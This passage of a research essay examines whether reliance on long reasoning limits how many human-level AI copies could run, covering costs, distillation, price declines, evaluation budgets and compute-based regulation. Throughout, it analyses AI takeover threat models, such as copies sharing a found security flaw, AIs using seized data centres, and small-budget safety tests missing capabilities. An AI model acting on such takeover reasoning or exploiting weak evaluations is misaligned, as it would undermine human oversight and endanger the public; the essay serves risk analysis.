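| 20% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 100% | 1% | 0.1% |

If 5% of tasks need 100 times the computation, longer thinking reduces the number of copies by about as much as using a model five times larger, which leaves 20% of the copies on the same fleet. The two reductions are equal when the share is about 4%. Below that, a developer can run more copies by keeping the smaller model and letting it think for longer when necessary. So the claim that inference scaling reduces the number of copies more than pre-training does isn't true in general, even with a fixed fleet.

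The calculation assumes that something can pick out the hard tasks. A copy could try every task with little compute first and use more only on failures, which raises the average compute per task only slightly, from 5.95 to 6, but this works only if failures are easy to detect. A copy that can't tell a bad plan from a good one would either stop too early or think for a long time about everything. METR (2026), in a review of ways to measure AI ability, points out that giving a model the same budget for every task can produce different results from giving it the same average budget and letting it use more on the difficult ones. Most published scores at high levels of inference therefore don't show how little compute a well-managed population of copies could work with.

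Nobody has measured how much remote work needs very long reasoning. The closest figure comes from the consultancy Bain & Company, which reports that the top 5% of AI users in a company often consume more tokens than everyone else combined. This shows only that token use is very uneven across users, since the heaviest users may do more tasks rather than tasks that need longer reasoning.

The share of work that needs long thinking would probably be higher in a takeover than in an office. Writing emails and moving files would still take little compute, but the AIs would also face problems no one had solved for them and opponents trying to stop them. But copies with small parts in a larger plan might never face the hardest of those problems. If a thousand copies need to get through the same kind of security system, one of them can use a lot of compute to find the flaw and then tell the rest.

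Longer thinking also affects what AIs could do with stolen hardware. Kidd argues that models which rely on long reasoning may be smaller and so easier to steal, but that a thief without much money or hardware couldn't get much work out of one. An AI that copied itself onto a few hacked servers, as Karnofsky imagined, would have the same difficulty. Ord makes an exception for thieves who need excellent results on only a few tasks, such as finding out how to obtain a biological weapon, because they could use a lot of computing power on each. Longer thinking is therefore a bigger obstacle to a plan that needs a large workforce than to one that depends on solving a few hard problems.

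### The price of the first human-level workers

The available chips limit how many copies could run, but the number people actually pay to run depends on whether the copies earn more than they cost. Ord argues that, before reasoning models, one would have expected the first human-level systems to cost much less than human labour. Their owners could have used the large profits to rent more chips and run more copies. If a copy did $100 worth of work for $10, its earnings could pay for ten copies.

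The number of copies stops growing if a copy costs more to run than it earns. Using ten times as much inference can make a task up to ten times as expensive, so Ord thinks there may be a period when human-level AIs exist but cost more than the people who could do the same work. Researchers could then study these AIs, and governments could watch demonstrations, before the AIs had much effect on the world. Ord accepts that "human-level" is a vague term for systems that are far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, and suggests asking, for each job, whether an AI costs more or less than the wage when it first does the job better than a person.

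Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 costs $1 to $10 to complete a debugging task for which a software engineer would earn $50 to $100. If every such task needed 100 times more inference, the AI would cost $100 to $1,000 per task and would almost always be more expensive than the engineer. If only 5% of tasks did, the average cost would be about $6 to $60, which is still usually cheaper than the engineer. The expensive period Ord describes, like his 1% figure, therefore assumes that the AI needs the extra thinking for most of its work.

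High prices are also less of an obstacle to takeover than to ordinary business. A company won't pay $1,000 for $100 of work, but a developer might run expensive copies at a loss to speed up its own research. An AI that had taken control of a data centre wouldn't have to pay to use it. Prices matter most to the part of the argument in which a modest number of AIs earn the money to run more copies.

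### What AI agents have cost so far

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord looks for evidence in METR's time horizons for software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete with a 50% success rate. Ord divides the cost of reaching a given horizon by the horizon's length. If a model needs $20 to reach a two-hour horizon, it costs $10 per hour of human work. This hourly cost stays the same if models take on tasks three times as long at three times the cost. If it rises from one model to the next, the best AIs are becoming more expensive relative to people.

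He took the figures from a METR chart that plots time horizon against cost for several models, with human engineers at $120 per hour. Each model has a range of task lengths at which it is cheapest. At that point o3 cost $40 per hour, while Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 cost only 40 cents. Beyond it, longer horizons became rapidly more expensive:

| Model | Point on the chart | Cost per hour of human work |
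|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Cheapest point | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Where its horizon stops growing | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 |
| GPT-5 | Two-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3 | Cheapest point | $40 |
| o3 | 1.5-hour tasks, its longest | $350 |

For GPT-5, going from 45-minute tasks to two-hour tasks raised the total cost from about $10 to $240, so tasks less than three times as long cost about 25 times as much. These are costs for work that fails half the time. One remedy is to retry until an attempt succeeds, and METR describes a measure for this, the cost of one attempt divided by its probability of success. At a 50% success rate, a successful task costs twice as much as a single attempt, even if recognising failures costs nothing.

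Ord finds moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. He notes that the chart covers only a few models, and that METR estimated the prices for o3 and GPT-5 from those of o1, so both may be several times cheaper than they appear.

Dividing the cost on METR's chart by two hours also overstates the hourly cost of a typical two-hour task, possibly by a lot. The charted cost is a limit on what the model may spend on any one task, and models often finish well below it. The limit has to be high enough for occasional successes on tasks much longer than two hours, because those successes help raise the estimated horizon to two hours. Epoch AI's $1 to $10 for an hour-long task is probably closer to what a user would pay.

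Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disagrees with Ord about whether the cost of finishing a task has grown faster than the length of the task. Ord's chart can't settle the question, because the two models that contribute most to its upward trend are the ones with uncertain prices. His finding that each model gets much more expensive near the limit of its ability is more reliable, since a wrong price would shift a model's whole curve without changing its shape.

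METR (2026), in *Expenditure Horizon*, studied that limit more directly by comparing people and AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. From interviews with two experienced contributors, METR estimated that making training 1% faster takes about 16 hours of human work, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 per hour. It then had six agents try to improve on an entry from March 2026, and looked for the budget below which an agent would make more progress than a person and above which it would make less.

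The budgets ranged from nothing to about $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, since their apparent improvements disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5.5 achieved about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. After more than $10,000 in total spending, the agents could find no more useful ideas, whereas people had kept finding improvements for more than a year. METR points out that cheaper agents wouldn't have changed the result much.

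Reasoning was also a small part of the cost of most runs, because experiments on the H100 chips that METR provided made up 70–90% of it. If experiments make up 80%, ten times as much reasoning would raise the total cost by a factor of 2.8, because only the remaining 20% grows. For research of this kind, longer thinking raises the cost of AI work by less than Ord's factor of ten, and the experiments would take up chips even if the copies thought very little.

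The speedrun is a hard test because people had already made it more than 30 times faster since it began, so the easy improvements were gone. The models tested are also no longer the best available. The Decoder points out that the study leaves out the newer Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.

Companies' spending on AI is easy to misread, and it gives a different impression. In April 2026, Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, said his team's compute cost "far beyond" what its employees cost, according to Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months and then limited spending to $1,500 per employee a month. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes software engineers who spend hundreds of dollars a day on fleets of coding agents.

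Few companies spend close to this much. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, which uses payment data from more than 70,000 American businesses, finds that the top 1% spent $7,449 per employee a month, less than half a typical engineer's salary. The median business spent $11.38. By July 2026 the median had risen to $11.95, according to PYMNTS's *Corporate America’s Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI*.

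Total spending can't show whether AI work is cheaper than human work, because it leaves out how much work the AI did. Spending $300 a day on agents is worthwhile for an engineer if they do the work of three colleagues, but not if they mostly produce code that somebody has to throw away. Catanzaro leads a deep-learning research team, which presumably uses its compute for large experiments as well as AI assistants.

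Wages also vary much more than these comparisons suggest. Bain reports that agents already cost more than offshore staff in a few areas of work. Karnofsky's remote worker could live anywhere with an internet connection. At $10 per hour of work, GPT-5 would cost a twelfth as much as an engineer who earns $120 an hour, but twice as much as someone who earns $5.

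## Why the reduction may be temporary

If human-level work takes a hundred times the usual computation, the same chips can do a hundredth as much of it. That reduction lasts only as long as the work needs that much computation. Developers can train later models to do the same work faster, and the price of any given level of performance has been falling fast.

### Expensive answers as training data

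Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer who has followed AI scaling for years, made the main reply to Kidd in a comment on *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*. He argues that a model like o1 is useful mainly for producing training data for the next model. When o1 reaches a right answer after many dead ends, its developer can cut them out and train the next model on the short path that remains, so the next model needs to search less to solve similar problems.

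Gwern thinks a developer facing the 1,000-fold deployment costs that Kidd expected has a good reason not to deploy the model. The developer can use the chips for more training instead, and soon have a better model that costs only 100 times more than people had originally expected, then 10 times more, then no more. The deployment overhang would then return, because the developer pays for the long reasoning once and every later copy benefits.

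Gwern also doubts that a developer can get very far without retraining, because extra search "asymptotes hard". If searching were enough, he says, computers would have solved chess in the 1960s, since they could easily examine more positions than a grandmaster does. He cites Jones's experiments with Hex, which measured how much search can be replaced by training. At the rate Jones found, about 50 times as much training would cut the compute needed for each move by a factor of 100.

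His account of what the labs were doing in January 2025 is partly guesswork. He thought OpenAI was training o3 on o1's answers, and that Anthropic had kept a large model private to use in training a smaller one. Ord mentions similar but unconfirmed reports about o3.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search

Distillation means training a model to directly give the answers that an earlier model reached only by long reasoning or search. The clearest example is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. It started from random play and learned without any human games (DeepMind, 2017).

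The program combines a neural network with a search, as does AlphaZero, the later method that Jones used for Hex. The network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and the search explores where the moves lead. The program can play the network's top-rated move immediately, or it can search first, running the network on each new position. According to Forethought, a search runs the network thousands of times, so it takes thousands of times as much computation as playing immediately.

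DeepMind repeated the following steps during training:

1. Two copies of the current network, both using search, play 25,000 games against each other. The search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone.
2. Training adjusts the network so that it predicts the moves the search preferred and the winner of each game.
3. The improved network guides the search in the next 25,000 games, so the search finds still better moves for the network to learn from.

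The program played 29 million games, which Ord calculates is about 1,160 rounds. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and within 72 hours it could beat that version by 100 games to none. It stopped improving after 40 days, when the network could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting the search. The final ratings use the Elo scale, on which a larger gap means a more one-sided match:

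| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| Best human players | Low 3,000s |
| AlphaGo Zero without search | 3,055 |

By the end of training, the network alone played at about the level of a human professional. Early in training, the program could reach that level only by searching, so the computation needed for a professional-level move fell by a factor of thousands in a few weeks. This supports Gwern's reply, because the many-copies argument requires only AIs of ordinary human ability.

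But after 1,160 rounds of distillation, AlphaGo Zero still needed the extra compute of search to play its best. On the Elo scale, a player rated *d* points below its opponent can expect to score 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)) of the available points. The network without search is rated 684 points below AlphaGo Lee, so it would score about 2% against it. Against AlphaGo Zero with search, it would score about one point in 211,000 games.

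### Inference during training for language models

Ord uses "inference during training" to mean running a model at length to produce data for training it or a successor. One use is to write text for pre-training. Ord estimates that the web still has about 30 times as much unused text as a GPT-4-level model needs, so developers are short of good text rather than text in general. A reasoning model could write many proofs and programs, and its developer could train the next model on those that pass an automatic check. For essays, the developer could have the model revise many drafts and keep only those it judges most original and accurate.

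A more ambitious use would copy AlphaGo Zero's training loop. A developer would let a model such as GPT-4o reason at length, train a new model to give the resulting answers without the reasoning, and repeat. Each round might take much less time than pre-training a model. In October 2025, Ord wrote that nobody had yet seen a lab make this work for language models, which he took as a reason for doubt.

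The most serious obstacle is probably that most work is hard to check, because it has no equivalent of the rules that determine who has won a game of Go. Readers who replied to Gwern pointed out that software can check a proof in a formal language but not one in ordinary English, and that a model might write a worse summary of a book after thinking for longer. One suggested scoring a summary by how easily someone could reconstruct the book from it. A developer could train on that score, but a bad summary could score well if it were stuffed with details. Ord accepts that the loop may work only in areas such as mathematics and coding.

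The loop could also plateau after a few rounds, as AlphaGo Zero eventually did after many, or each round might take too long. Each new model might also need many more parameters to absorb what the last one worked out by reasoning, which would make every token require more computation. But models would have to grow very quickly to cancel the benefit of using fewer tokens. If a model has three times as many active parameters but needs a hundredth as many tokens, each task still takes about 33 times less computation.

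There is evidence that language models now need less reasoning for the same results. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Anthropic also made its models' reasoning much less wordy between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

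These comparisons show that later models reason less for the same result, as Gwern predicted, but they don't show that distillation was the cause, which was his explanation. Better pre-training can have the same effect, as it seems to have had in GPT-6 Astra.

Developers train small models on the written reasoning of large ones, but Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. It also expects that models below some minimum size will never be good general-purpose agents. A small model that matches a large one on exam questions might therefore be unable to do a remote worker's job.

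If inference during training works well, the expensive stage could take place out of public view. Gwern thinks outsiders may never see the intermediate models, and Ord points out that EU rules require oversight of a model only when its developer puts it on the market. The developer would then release only the cheap final model, and researchers and governments would miss the expensive period in which Ord hoped they could study human-level AIs.

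### The falling price of a fixed level of performance

Distillation is one of several reasons that AI work gets cheaper. Epoch AI measured their combined effect by finding the lowest cost of reaching a given benchmark score at various times over three years. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) describes this work, which used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost is per question, so cheaper tokens don't reduce it if a model needs proportionally more of them.

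Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, which compounds to a roughly 13-fold fall per year. The cost fell faster on the mathematics tests, by 50–52% per quarter, and more slowly on the games, by 39–43%. Rougher evidence suggests a similar pace back to 2021.

At 13-fold a year, a task that costs a hundred times too much becomes affordable in less than two years:

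*log 100 ÷ log 13 ≈ 1.8 years, or about 22 months*

Kidd's factor of 1,000 would take about 32 months.

The price fell much faster between one pair of models. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, for about 30 cents a question. (Roodman and Bye call it o3, but the model OpenAI released on the date they give was the smaller o3-mini.) Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall. The average trend would have given about a 47-fold fall in 18 months, so this pair is a poor basis for a forecast.

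The pace also depends on how new the level of performance is. Just after a model first reaches a score, the cost of matching it falls by 66% per quarter, but two years later it falls by only 32% per quarter. If the rate slows steadily between those figures, the cost falls a hundredfold about 16 months after a model first reaches the score. The decline can also be uneven. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), the cost of reaching a given score on FrontierMath changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

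Other researchers have found slower declines. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, also measured the cost of completing benchmarks and found that it fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates that the price per token, adjusted for model quality, fell by only about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, and didn't fall at all in the last seven months.

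Zhu's figure is lower partly because it covers the whole range of models on sale, while Epoch AI looks for the cheapest one that reaches a score. Someone who wants to run as many copies as possible would choose the cheapest adequate model, so Epoch AI's approach fits the many-copies argument better. But Zhu couldn't establish that the quality-adjusted price of a completed task had fallen. The data for that question covered only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch AI found to be cheapest at some level, so they don't contradict Epoch AI's result.

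Benchmarks also leave out some of the cost of real work. Mira, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, argues that the full cost includes failed attempts, checking and a person's approval, and would probably fall much more slowly than the cost measured on benchmarks. AIs trying to take over wouldn't need a person's approval, but they would still have to find and correct their own mistakes.

### Counting the same chips twice

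A lower price doesn't always mean that the same chips can run more copies. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of AI prices, reports that the price per token of reasoning models fell from 83 times that of other models to 0.51 times within two quarters, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Chips and software can't have become 160 times as efficient in six months. Much of the change must have come from competition, which lowers prices without letting a chip run more copies.

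Better hardware is also part of the reason prices are falling. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 chip does about 37 times as much computation per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, an improvement of roughly 1.5-fold a year. Multiplying the fall in price by the growth in the world's computing power counts this improvement twice, because better chips also contributed to that growth.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these effects. They used open-weight models, which sell for close to what they cost to run because any company can offer them, and then divided out the improvement in hardware. They found that the computation needed for the same result fell about threefold a year. Only this fall increases the number of copies that a fixed set of chips can run.

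| Measure | Annual fall | Time to undo a 100-fold cost | Time to undo a 1,000-fold cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye, cost of a score | 13-fold | 1.8 years | 2.7 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, cost of a score | 5- to 10-fold | 2.0–2.9 years | 3.0–4.3 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, computation only | 3-fold | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| Zhu, price per token | 40% | 9.0 years | 13.5 years |

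The 22-month figure is therefore a good estimate of when the work becomes affordable, but the number of copies would take more than four years to recover on a fixed fleet. Real fleets grow, and Epoch AI expects capacity to increase 3.4-fold a year in the long run. Together with a threefold annual fall in computation, that would allow roughly ten times as many copies each year, so a hundredfold reduction would take about two years to make up. Multiplying the 13-fold fall in price by 3.4 would give 15 months, which is too short because it counts the hardware twice.

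### The newest models stay expensive

These figures all describe the cost of matching an earlier result, but developers keep moving on to better ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the best models became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, even as older levels of performance became cheaper. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending on inference. The share was much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and on competition mathematics.

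This supports Ord's worry about the rising cost of the best agents. Redwood Research's objection about longer tasks applies less here, because Gundlach and colleagues compared models on the same questions. The newest capability could therefore always be expensive and scarce at first, and a hundredfold reduction could apply to each new generation even as it fades for the previous one.

The same supply of chips could then run very different numbers of agents, depending on the model. According to Epoch AI, the chips that could run 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro by the end of 2027 could run only 30 to 60 million on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. If customers prefer the best models, too few chips may be left to run billions of cheaper copies.

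Whether this scarcity weakens the many-copies argument depends on how capable the copies have to be. Amodei's country of geniuses would consist of AIs well above human level, which could remain scarce for some time after the first one appeared. Karnofsky's argument requires only AIs that can do a remote worker's job. Because that level of ability is fixed, the cost of matching the first model to reach it should start to fall, even if the best AIs become more capable and more expensive.

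By then, people would have had time to study human-level AIs and prepare for larger numbers of them. The more capable AIs of that time might help people defend themselves, but they might also be dangerous in much smaller numbers.

### How long the delay might last

As a hypothetical example, suppose that the first AI able to do a remote worker's job needs 100 times the usual computation on every task, and that its developer's fleet could otherwise supply the equivalent of 7 million workers. The developer would start with 70,000:

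| | At first | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same chips, computation per task falls 3-fold a year | 70,000 | 210,000 | 630,000 |
| Growing fleet, 10 times as many workers a year | 70,000 | 700,000 | 7 million |

If the number of chips kept growing, the number of copies would return to 7 million after two years. Each task would still take about 11 times the usual computation, but the additional chips would make up for that.

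The delay would be shorter if only some tasks needed so much computation. If 5% did, the average computation per task would rise about sixfold. The growing fleet would offset that increase in about nine months, and a fixed fleet would take about 20 months.

These estimates assume that the cost of using AI for remote work falls as quickly as the cost of using it to answer benchmark questions has. The delay would be longer if distilled models proved too brittle for the work, and longer still if the work were hard to check. It could be shorter if a developer had already completed several rounds of training on expensive reasoning before outsiders knew it had a human-level model.

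The running costs that Kidd expected to hold back thieves would also fall as later models needed less computation. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that models running on consumer hardware could match the performance of the best models within about a year.

The delay also starts when the first expensive model can do the job. If long reasoning makes that happen a year or two earlier, the large population of copies may arrive no later than it would have without inference scaling.

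## Capability that rises after a model is released

The delay affects models that can do a job only by thinking at great length. But longer thinking also helps models that people already use. If a model solves harder problems when it gets more tokens, its ability isn't fixed when training ends. It also depends on how much computation someone later uses for each task, and on the software and hardware they have by then.

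### Three ways to improve a finished model

The quickest way to make a released model more capable is to raise its budget, the most computation it may use on one task. This can require only a change of setting, such as the reasoning effort of OpenAI's gpt-oss models.

Better software around the model can also make it more capable after release. This software, called a scaffold, gives the model tools, passes it the results and controls what it remembers. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3 when its scaffold preserved its earlier reasoning. Once someone has written a better scaffold, every copy of the model can use it.

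With more chips, an operator can let each copy use more computation without running fewer copies, though the chips alone don't make any single copy more capable. In 2025, Ord suggested that leading companies might already have 100 times the effective computing power of the first data centres that could serve GPT-4, counting gains in efficiency as well as new hardware.

None of these three changes requires new training or alters the model's parameters, so a regulator who looked only at training would miss the improvement.

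Larger budgets and better software are often needed together. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a long task can easily exceed that limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold that had the model summarise its earlier work whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens, then continue from the summary. This let a single attempt use tens of millions of tokens.

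Training still limits how much a model can gain from a larger inference budget. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that many earlier models soon stopped improving as their budgets grew. They lost track of what they had done, recovered badly from failures and couldn't plan far ahead. Models released since November 2025 have made much better use of large budgets.

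### Many quick copies or a few that think for longer

The operator of a fleet can decide how to divide the chips between ordinary work and long thinking, and can change the division at any time. Suppose the chips can run 10 million copies, each finishing ten tasks a day on the usual budget. The operator moves 1% of the chips to tasks that get 1,000 times the usual budget. That 1% could have run 100,000 copies, which would have finished 1 million ordinary tasks a day:

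*1,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1,000 long-budget tasks a day*

The remaining chips can still run 9.9 million copies. Other divisions give these results:

| Share of chips on long-budget tasks | Ordinary copies | Ordinary tasks a day | Long-budget tasks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 million | 100 million | 0 |
| 1% | 9.9 million | 99 million | 1,000 |
| 10% | 9 million | 90 million | 10,000 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |

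In the second row, 1% of the chips run tasks with the long budget, but those are only about one task in 99,000. If 1% of all tasks needed 1,000 times the usual computation, they would take up about 91% of the chips.

By Ord's rule of thumb, 1,000 times as much inference is equivalent to about 126 times as much training compute. The rule is unreliable for increases that large unless answers are easy to check, so performance on the 1,000 tasks might improve much less.

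In this example, an ordinary task takes 2.4 hours. A thousand attempts run in parallel would also take 2.4 hours, but a single chain of reasoning 1,000 times as long would take 100 days. McFadyen and colleagues found that parallel attempts helped most with self-contained questions and least when the model had to work step by step inside a computer system. Breaking into a network requires that kind of step-by-step work, so using more copies might not speed it up much.

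The last row of the table shows the reduction that Kidd and Ord describe, from the work of 10 million copies to that of only 10,000. This reduction is reassuring only if the AIs need the large budget for most of their work. If they need it for only a few hard problems, the operator can use a small share of the chips to solve those at the highest level the model can reach, and keep nearly all of the population running on the rest.

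The operator could also alternate, using the whole fleet for a week on 700,000 long-budget tasks, such as planning and looking for flaws in software, and then returning to 10 million quick copies to act on the results. Customers would notice a week without service, but they probably wouldn't notice a 1% loss of capacity. Developers already concentrate chips on single problems, as OpenAI did with about 10,000 agents for its Navier–Stokes result.

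If the fleet's capacity grows 3.4-fold in a year, the rate Epoch AI expects in the long run, the operator can go back to running 10 million ordinary copies and also use the additional chips for 240,000 long-budget tasks a day.

The reduction in copies remains an obstacle if even routine parts of a remote worker's job need the large inference budget. The operator would then have 10,000 workers and couldn't run more by giving each a smaller budget. Those workers would become cheaper to run, as in the previous estimates, but until then their numbers alone wouldn't make them dangerous.

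### Tests at several budgets

Evaluators also have to choose a budget, and until recently most chose a fairly small one. For the March 2026 study, AISI and the security company Irregular set much larger budgets on their private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns (a turn is one step by the model). Recent models made productive use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators typically allow.

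About 8% of AISI's tasks fell only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, the pattern OpenAI had shown for o1 on mathematics. The runs were also cheap. With the 50-million-token limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, which a criminal could easily afford. (AISI counts all the text the model reads as well as what it writes, so 50 million tokens cost far less than 50 million tokens of new reasoning would.)

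McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, then tested whether the result held outside hacking. They ran three successive models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks. Each model made ten attempts at every task and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the attempts, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and in the other half it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved.

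They compared scores at their own token limits with scores at the largest budgets that evaluators typically use:

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench, work at a command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
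| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench, medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

Budgets may still matter on the two software benchmarks despite the small gains there, because evaluators already use large budgets for them and the study raised the limit by less than a factor of two. AISI's later summary, *More compute, more capability*, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model stopped improving within the typical budget of 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, by running a program or trying an attack, and helps little when feedback is weak.

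These gains are probably larger than an ordinary user would see. The study counted a task as solved if any submitted answer was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the model found out which answers were right and 8.3 points when it didn't. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

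The difference between old and new models matters more for safety testing. Newer models solved harder tasks more reliably, and their advantage was often clearest at large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while the later ones mostly kept improving. In a separate set of 71 hacking tasks, all ten models AISI tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. A test that keeps the same small budget may therefore underestimate each new model by more than the one before.

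AISI has also worked out how the token budget changes the length of task that models can handle. It uses time horizons like METR's, but for hacking tasks and at an 80% success rate. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon from about 2 hours to 14 hours for the best models, and from 40 minutes to 4 hours for another recent model. The trend in horizons over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so the apparent speed of progress depends partly on how many tokens the testers allow.

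The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in the set would take a person 12 hours, according to AISI. But even if it is somewhat too high, it suggests that longer thinking reduces the amount of work a fleet can do by less than the token counts imply. The budget rose 20-fold and the horizon sevenfold:

*20 ÷ 7 ≈ 2.9*

If the models used their whole budgets, they needed about three times as many tokens to do each hour's worth of human work, so the chips could do about a third as much work, not a twentieth. Redwood Research makes this distinction between thinking longer about the same task and taking on longer tasks.

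### What a small-budget safety test can miss

Developers and governments use tests like these to decide whether a model is safe to release. If the score is still rising when the test stops, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase could turn an acceptable risk into an unacceptable one.

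An attacker also needs fewer runs than a tester, who has to repeat many tasks several times to estimate a success rate. The attacker may need only one success on one task. The operator who moved 1% of the fleet to long-budget tasks would give each task 1,000 times the usual number of tokens, or 2.5 billion if the usual budget is AISI's 2.5 million. Few tests have used nearly that many, though AISI mentions that a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on Epoch AI's MirrorCode, in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, and made progress that earlier models couldn't.

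A model can show strong capabilities on a small token budget. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of AISI's longest hacking tasks even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. The tasks had become too easy for models like these, so testers would have learned little from a larger budget unless they also had harder tasks.

Harder tasks mostly take longer, and longer tasks need larger token budgets. AISI finds that the computation an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A task that takes a person a minute needs thousands of tokens, an hour's task needs millions, and a week's work needs billions. The Last Ones, an AISI test that simulates an attack on a computer network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

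METR has faced the same problem. It gives each model six runs at every task, with limits on tokens and time, and then checks whether the model had enough tokens (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). By May 2026 its tasks were too short for the best models, and METR warned that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it added tasks that take people far longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes models' abilities in AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

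Testing on such long tasks is expensive. AISI's most expensive runs cost almost $60 each and used up to 50 million tokens. At that rate, a billion tokens would cost about $1,200, and running each of 100 week-long tasks six times would cost at least $720,000. AISI is trying to predict results at large budgets from cheaper runs, but it isn't yet clear how well that will work.

METR counts a task as long only if people couldn't easily split it up. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, and a thousand copies of an AI could each solve one. Debugging a complicated system can take a long time however many agents are available, when each repair exposes the next fault.

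The new METR tests also included work that is hard to score automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If AISI is right that extra computation helps mainly when a model can check its work, it may do little for this kind of judgement. Long thinking would then make an AI population much better at hacking and programming without making it equally good at strategy.

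### Rules based on training compute

Several laws use training compute as a rough measure of a model's capability. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which places additional obligations on its developer. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, together with a company's revenue, to decide which companies must meet its transparency requirements.

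Ord argues that a model below such a line could perform like one above it. His example is a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that performs like one trained with 10²⁷, well past both lines. By his rule of thumb, the same model would need only about 27 times the usual inference to match a model at the EU's line of 10²⁵ FLOP, and about 720 times to match one at California's line of 10²⁶. The rule is uncertain enough that the first figure could be anywhere from 10 to 100, and the second from 100 to 10,000. The EU's line therefore looks easier to get around than California's for a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP.

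Ord expects people to do this first for a small number of important tasks, perhaps with 100,000 times the usual inference. But he doesn't conclude that governments should abandon these lines. He notes that extra inference often stops helping past some point, and that going further takes substantial research and engineering. Models above the line can also use long thinking, so the most capable models will probably still be ones trained with a lot of compute.

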